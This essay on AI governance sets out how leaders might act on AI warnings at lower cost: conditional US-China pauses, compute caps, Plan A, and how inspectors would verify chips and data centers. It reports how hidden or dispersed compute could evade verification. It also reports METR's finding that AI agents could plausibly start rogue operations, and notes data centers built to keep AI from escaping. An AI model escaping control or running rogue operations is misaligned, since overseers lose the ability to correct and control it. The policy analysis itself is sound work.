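Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, cited the Cuban missile crisis in testimony to a House committee in 2025. He said that the superpowers had stepped back from nuclear war, and that the United States should similarly be open to a verified deal with China on superintelligence. In the same testimony he called for faster AI development to beat China commercially and militarily. Rendall and colleagues use the crisis to show how much risk a government will accept to stop a rival, and Betts and Reiter disagree about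 how close it came to war. People draw such different lessons from the crisis that it cannot do much to settle which one applies to AI.

Historians study the warnings of 1941 and 1973 because the attacks came and did great damage. A leader who ignored a warning that turned out to be false usually left nothing to investigate, so famous failures cannot show how often a warning deserves action. Such cases also exclude any disaster so complete that nobody could study it afterward, the kind that the most serious AI warnings describe.

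Two cases are also too few to show which differences matter. If each of the six points in the table had only two possible answers, there would be 64 combinations, and 1941 and 1973 would cover two of them. Even a single case can be hard to classify. Riekhof and Lin list the 1973 war as a surprise attack, alongside Pearl Harbor. The label fits Israeli intelligence on October 5 well, but by the next morning Meir expected war within hours.

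The American debate over the hydrogen bomb in 1949 is a closer match for AI than either 1941 or 1973. Scientists warned about a weapon their own country would build, and their opponents feared a rival would build it first. But a hydrogen bomb cannot pursue its own goals or help design a better bomb. Wildeford and Delaney think such differences may require new ideas for AI. Hendrycks and Khoja, who disagree with them about sabotage, also say their own argument rests on the features of AI, not on the nuclear parallel.

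## How can a leader act on a warning at a lower price?

A leader who fears the consequences of one response can often choose another. Under the decision rule, acting is worthwhile when p·r·L is greater than C + (1 − p)·q·W. A good substitute lowers the cost of acting (C) or the risk of provocation (q) without reducing protection (r) too much.

### An alert before mobilization

An alert costs less than mobilization because reservists stay at work, and it alarms the other side less because fewer troops move. But it protects less, because only the forces already in place get ready. In an invented example, L and W are both 100. Mobilization averts 40 percent of the loss and costs 5, while an alert averts 20 percent and costs 1. If the warning is false, mobilization has a 20 percent chance of provoking an attack, and an alert has a 5 percent chance.

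| Chance the warning is true (p) | Net gain from an alert | Net gain from mobilization |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | −1 | −13 |
| 0.4 | 4 | −1 |
| 0.6 | 9 | 11 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 23 |

At p = 0.4, the leader should order an alert but not mobilize. Mobilization becomes the better choice at about p = 0.54. An alert therefore suits a doubtful warning, but a leader who still does not mobilize once the warning is credible gives up half the protection that mobilization would provide. Israel's leaders took this risk on October 5, 1973, when they put the regular army on its highest alert but did not call up the reserves.

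Alerts also become harder to justify when they are repeated and no attack comes. Earlier in 1973, Israel had raised its readiness for several months at considerable expense, and no attack came. That probably weakened the case for another expensive precaution in October.

### Reversible and hidden steps

Leaders can cancel an alert quickly, which limits the harm if the warning proves false. On the night of October 24, 1973, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev suggested that he might send troops to Egypt without the United States. American officials raised the alert level of their forces around the world and began lowering it within days. The Soviets did not send troops. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger wanted Moscow to notice the alert and hoped to keep it out of the news, but it was public by morning.

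An enemy cannot react to a step he does not see, so concealment lowers q. But a hidden step can only limit the damage from an attack, because it gives the enemy no reason to call the attack off. Ukraine's quiet dispersal of its aircraft in February 2022 saved many of them but could not deter Moscow. An enemy who discovers secret preparations may also mistake them for the start of a surprise attack, which makes q higher than if the leader had acted openly. Small steps are easier to hide, and some are very useful, such as the prearranged signal that put the Soviet navy on alert in June 1941.

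### Reassuring the opponent while preparing

On July 30, 1914, the French government ordered its troops to stay about ten kilometers back from the German border. It wanted to avoid an incident and to show Britain that France was not the aggressor. France mobilized two days later but kept the order in force. This lowered q and the diplomatic part of C but left a strip of territory undefended. Germany attacked anyway, but it had no real incident to cite and accused the French of air raids that had not happened.

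A verbal assurance, such as Israel's message of October 5, is less convincing than a withdrawal because a state planning to attack can say the same things. In Jervis's deterrence model, an opponent may interpret reassurance as fear and become more likely to attack. A leader can reduce that danger by also preparing openly. The US-China channel for AI incidents is another form of reassurance.

### Pausing only if the rival does

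When a leader fears giving a rival the advantage, the closest equivalent is a pause conditional on the rival pausing too. In the decision rule, this lowers C because the leader does not lose ground to the rival, and raises r because the rival is no longer building the same danger.

Dario Amodei has moved toward the idea of a joint pause. In February 2026 he told Ross Douthat that he was skeptical of AI treaties, but that countries might conceivably agree to avoid a particular technical path, such as models that keep learning after release. On December 6 he wrote that American companies should pause only as part of a global pause that included China. He called the chances of China joining "very low" but said "we should try", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*,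 adds that he wanted the pause to be verifiable.

A leader commits to little when he promises to act on a condition he expects to fail. The condition becomes a real offer only when he says what the other side would have to do and how anyone could check that it had. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes.

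### What would inspectors have to check?

Nobody can measure the danger of a model directly, so most proposals measure computing power. Inspectors would need to know where the chips are, what each large data center is doing and how much computation goes into each training run. The usual unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which would ban training runs above a fixed size. The limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold difference.

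New chips are the easiest to track because so few companies are involved in making them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced logic chips, three companies make the special memory they need, and ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print them. Inside a declared data center, inspectors could install tamper-proof cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun samples of the declared work. If they still had doubts, they could have the power cut. Koopmanschap and Barten think that tracking new chips and inspecting declared data centers are both feasible, though some of the methods are unfinished.

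Undeclared chips are much harder to find. In satellite images, data centers are recognizable mostly by their cooling equipment, which is less distinctive at smaller sites. Chip counts in the table are in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia AI chip.

| Chips at the site | Approximate power | Outward signs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 130 megawatts | Very large power supply and cooling plant |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers that look out of place on a building of its size |
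| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Almost none, since everything fits in a 12-meter container |

The evidence for the satellite threshold is thin. It comes from one study, in which an automated classifier found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies can presumably do better, but a government hiding a site will also try harder to conceal it than an ordinary company would. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

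The larger sites would need an unusual power supply. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that reactors like those on some aircraft carriers could power them without the public grid. A government could also put the chips under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds this technically feasible for 100,000 H100-equivalents but uneconomic, mainly because large training runs need a lot of hands-on maintenance. Underground sites would be easier to maintain.

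Another way to cheat is to spread the chips across many sites. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) considers clusters of 16 chips, each hidden behind the electricity meter of a larger business. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 130 such hosts, and each host adds people who might reveal the scheme. A run of that size would be legal under two of the four proposed limits but would be 100 times the strictest limit.

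Ideas are harder to police than hardware. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that checks on monitored chips cannot stop researchers from improving algorithms in a small secret data center and running them there. Better algorithms make the hidden chips more dangerous even if their number stays the same.

### How long could a pause last?

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leader and a follower who is six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by copying the leader. If the leader stops, the follower catches up after

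**ln(1 + δG / a) / δ**

months, where G is the gap in ability, a is the monthly progress from the follower's own research, and δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month. There is less to copy as the gap narrows, so progress slows. In Gan's main example, copying accounts for 81 percent of the follower's initial progress, and the follower needs 12 months to catch up. The simpler formula L / (1 − f) gives six, so a unilateral pause could last longer than that formula implies if the follower depends heavily on copying.

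If both countries pause, the gap stays the same, but in this model they keep adding chips, so a country that starts cheating later needs less time to catch up. It needs 12 months if it starts when the pause begins, 8.6 months if it starts a year later, and 5.7 months if it starts two years later. The longer the pause lasts, the less time inspectors have to catch cheating.

Inspections can deter cheating without being certain to catch it. Gan values mutual restraint at 2.5 for each country, a race at 1 and successful cheating at 3.2. Suppose that inspectors catch a cheat in time with probability c, and that the two countries then go back to racing. Cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2c on average, so it is no better than restraint once c reaches about 32 percent. Detection at that rate would still be a poor safeguard, because a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

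Meeting even this standard costs more as the available time shrinks. In the example, monitoring would no longer be worth its cost to the two countries after 18.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last 31.8 months, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement could not start. At the original cost, requiring the follower to match the leader's safety research would extend the agreement from 18.9 to 25.5 months. The payoffs and costs are invented, so the direction of these changes is more useful than the exact durations.

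The model also gives Washington a reason to negotiate while it is ahead. A follower that was still six months behind but had as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, too little time for an agreement at Gan's original monitoring cost.

### A plan to delay superintelligence to 2040

The most detailed plan for a conditional pause is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. *AI 2040* presents a scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without government action, but the United States and China delay it by ten years. They reach a deal in 2029, pause development in 2035 when AI is as capable as the best human experts, and resume in 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the six authors, told Axios' *First look* that companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights".

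Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the text, explains the main proposal, Plan A. The two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace existing ones, and move them into licensed data centers that both sides audit. They would then raise the permitted level of AI ability together. During the long pause, AI systems would work on alignment inside data centers built to keep them from escaping.

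Plan A estimates that investigators could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret project with the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. This may be optimistic. Koopmanschap and Barten think that about a million of the roughly 20 million AI chips, or 5 percent, might remain unaccounted for. One country is unlikely to hold all of them, but a government that had hidden even half would have 2.5 percent of the total, which is more than Plan A allows for.

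The authors do not recommend a much longer pause, partly because of the hidden chips. Astral Codex Ten adds that arms control agreements tend to collapse, and that better chips and algorithms could eventually let people build dangerous AI with ordinary university equipment.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* raises the most serious technical objection to Plan A. The plan restrains software but lets computing power grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project itself estimates that ten times more computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year might take two weeks, and if it collapsed in 2040, less than a day.

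Plan A is meant to prevent this by letting each country destroy the other's data centers if the other cheats. American data centers would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and Chinese ones would be in Canada, within reach of the United States. Forethought doubts that either government would carry out the threat, because its rival would retaliate and both would lose most of their computing power. A country that expected its rival to hesitate could still cheat.

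The politics may be harder than the engineering. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will not accept permanent second place, and that Washington should threaten to restrict trade to get a mutual deal. Plan A instead offers China a chance to catch up. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, replies that Washington is most likely to reject the very concessions that would attract Beijing, such as access to American algorithms.

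### A cap on new data centers

A simpler proposal would limit how many gigawatts of new data centers the United States and China could build. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a blog post written before Xi's September visit, argues that AI systems need huge amounts of new capacity to improve themselves, so even a rough limit would cause a significant delay. It proposes inspections modeled on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Countries would declare their largest data centers, account for their chips and admit inspectors at short notice.

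A site that uses a gigawatt is too big to hide, so a cap would be easier to check than a ban on certain kinds of research. It would also address the objection to Plan A from Forethought, which leans toward freezing hardware first and letting software improve slowly. In Gan's model, the time available to catch a cheat shrinks only because computing power keeps growing, so a complete freeze would stop it from shrinking.

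But a cap would leave existing data centers running, and companies could still use them to train better models. Software improvements also leak more easily than chips do, which would help a hidden project. A freeze at present totals would leave the United States with roughly seven to ten times China's computing power, which Beijing would find hard to accept. The nuclear precedent is also weaker than the post suggests. The agency's inspections mainly cover countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, while the United States and the Soviet Union limited their own arsenals through separate treaties. North Korea joined the nonproliferation treaty but later left it and tested a bomb.

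### Building a lead to spend on safety

A country that cannot get an agreement might try to build a large enough lead to pause alone. A longer lead lowers C because the country can stop for some time without falling behind. The AI Futures Project includes a version of this strategy among its alternatives, and SmarterX summarizes it as "burn the lead with strong safety regulation".

But a government or company that has won a lead may not want to give it up. It can always find a reason to put this off, since nobody knows the exact size of the lead and the next model may look even more valuable than the last. When American intelligence discovered in 1961 that the United States was ahead in long-range missiles, Kennedy kept building them. Anthropic did give up some of its lead with its six-week delay, but that is a small example.

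In Gan's main example, most of the benefit of better security comes from using the added lead to pause for longer. A leader that pauses for 12 months faces a 29 percent chance of global catastrophe. If better security halves the rate of copying, the chance falls to 25 percent with the same pause, and to 18 percent if the leader also pauses for the three extra months that security provides.

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wants democracies to keep advanced chips from their adversaries and build up their lead in AI. He values that lead mainly as protection against autocracies, and compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Someone who values a lead for this reason will find it hard to give any of it up.

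A government could make the promise to pause more believable by deciding in advance what would trigger it. IFP, an American think tank, suggests setting thresholds for risky kinds of automated AI research. If companies crossed one, the government would give them incentives to move people and chips to other work, such as applying existing AI. This reduces the expected loss from acting on a warning, because nobody slows down unless the evidence gets worse. The plan works only if someone can detect in time that a threshold has been crossed.

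### Steps that need no rival's consent

Conditional pauses, capacity caps and Plan A all need China's agreement, but an American company or government can take other steps immediately. The step that sacrifices the least is to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. This makes the estimate of p more accurate and gives up almost none of the lead, but it raises r only if someone acts on what the evaluators find.

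Outsiders had already gained deeper access before Amodei's offer in September. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the evaluator METR more non-public information and more editorial independence for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) than in earlier assessments. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start small rogue operations but could not make them very hard to stop. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that without deeper access, outsiders might soon be unable to check companies' claims about loss of control.

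Amodei's June essay goes further and proposes letting the government block a release. Independent testers would examine the most powerful models for dangers in hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. This could raise r, because a company would have to respond to a bad result. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the main safety measures under discussion in the United States would affect the race with China by perhaps 1 or 2 percent.

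A badly designed rule could still do harm. Gan tests a cap on monthly risk that applies only to the leader. The cap lowers the chance of a catastrophe caused by the leader from 75 to 65 percent, but raises the global chance from 80 to 97 percent. It slows the leader most when its AI is already very capable, which lets a less careful follower catch up at the most dangerous stage. This result depends on pessimistic assumptions about both countries. In the same model, the global risk falls to 41 percent if the leader devotes 5 percent of its computing power to capability research and 25 percent to safety research throughout, without any agreement from the follower.
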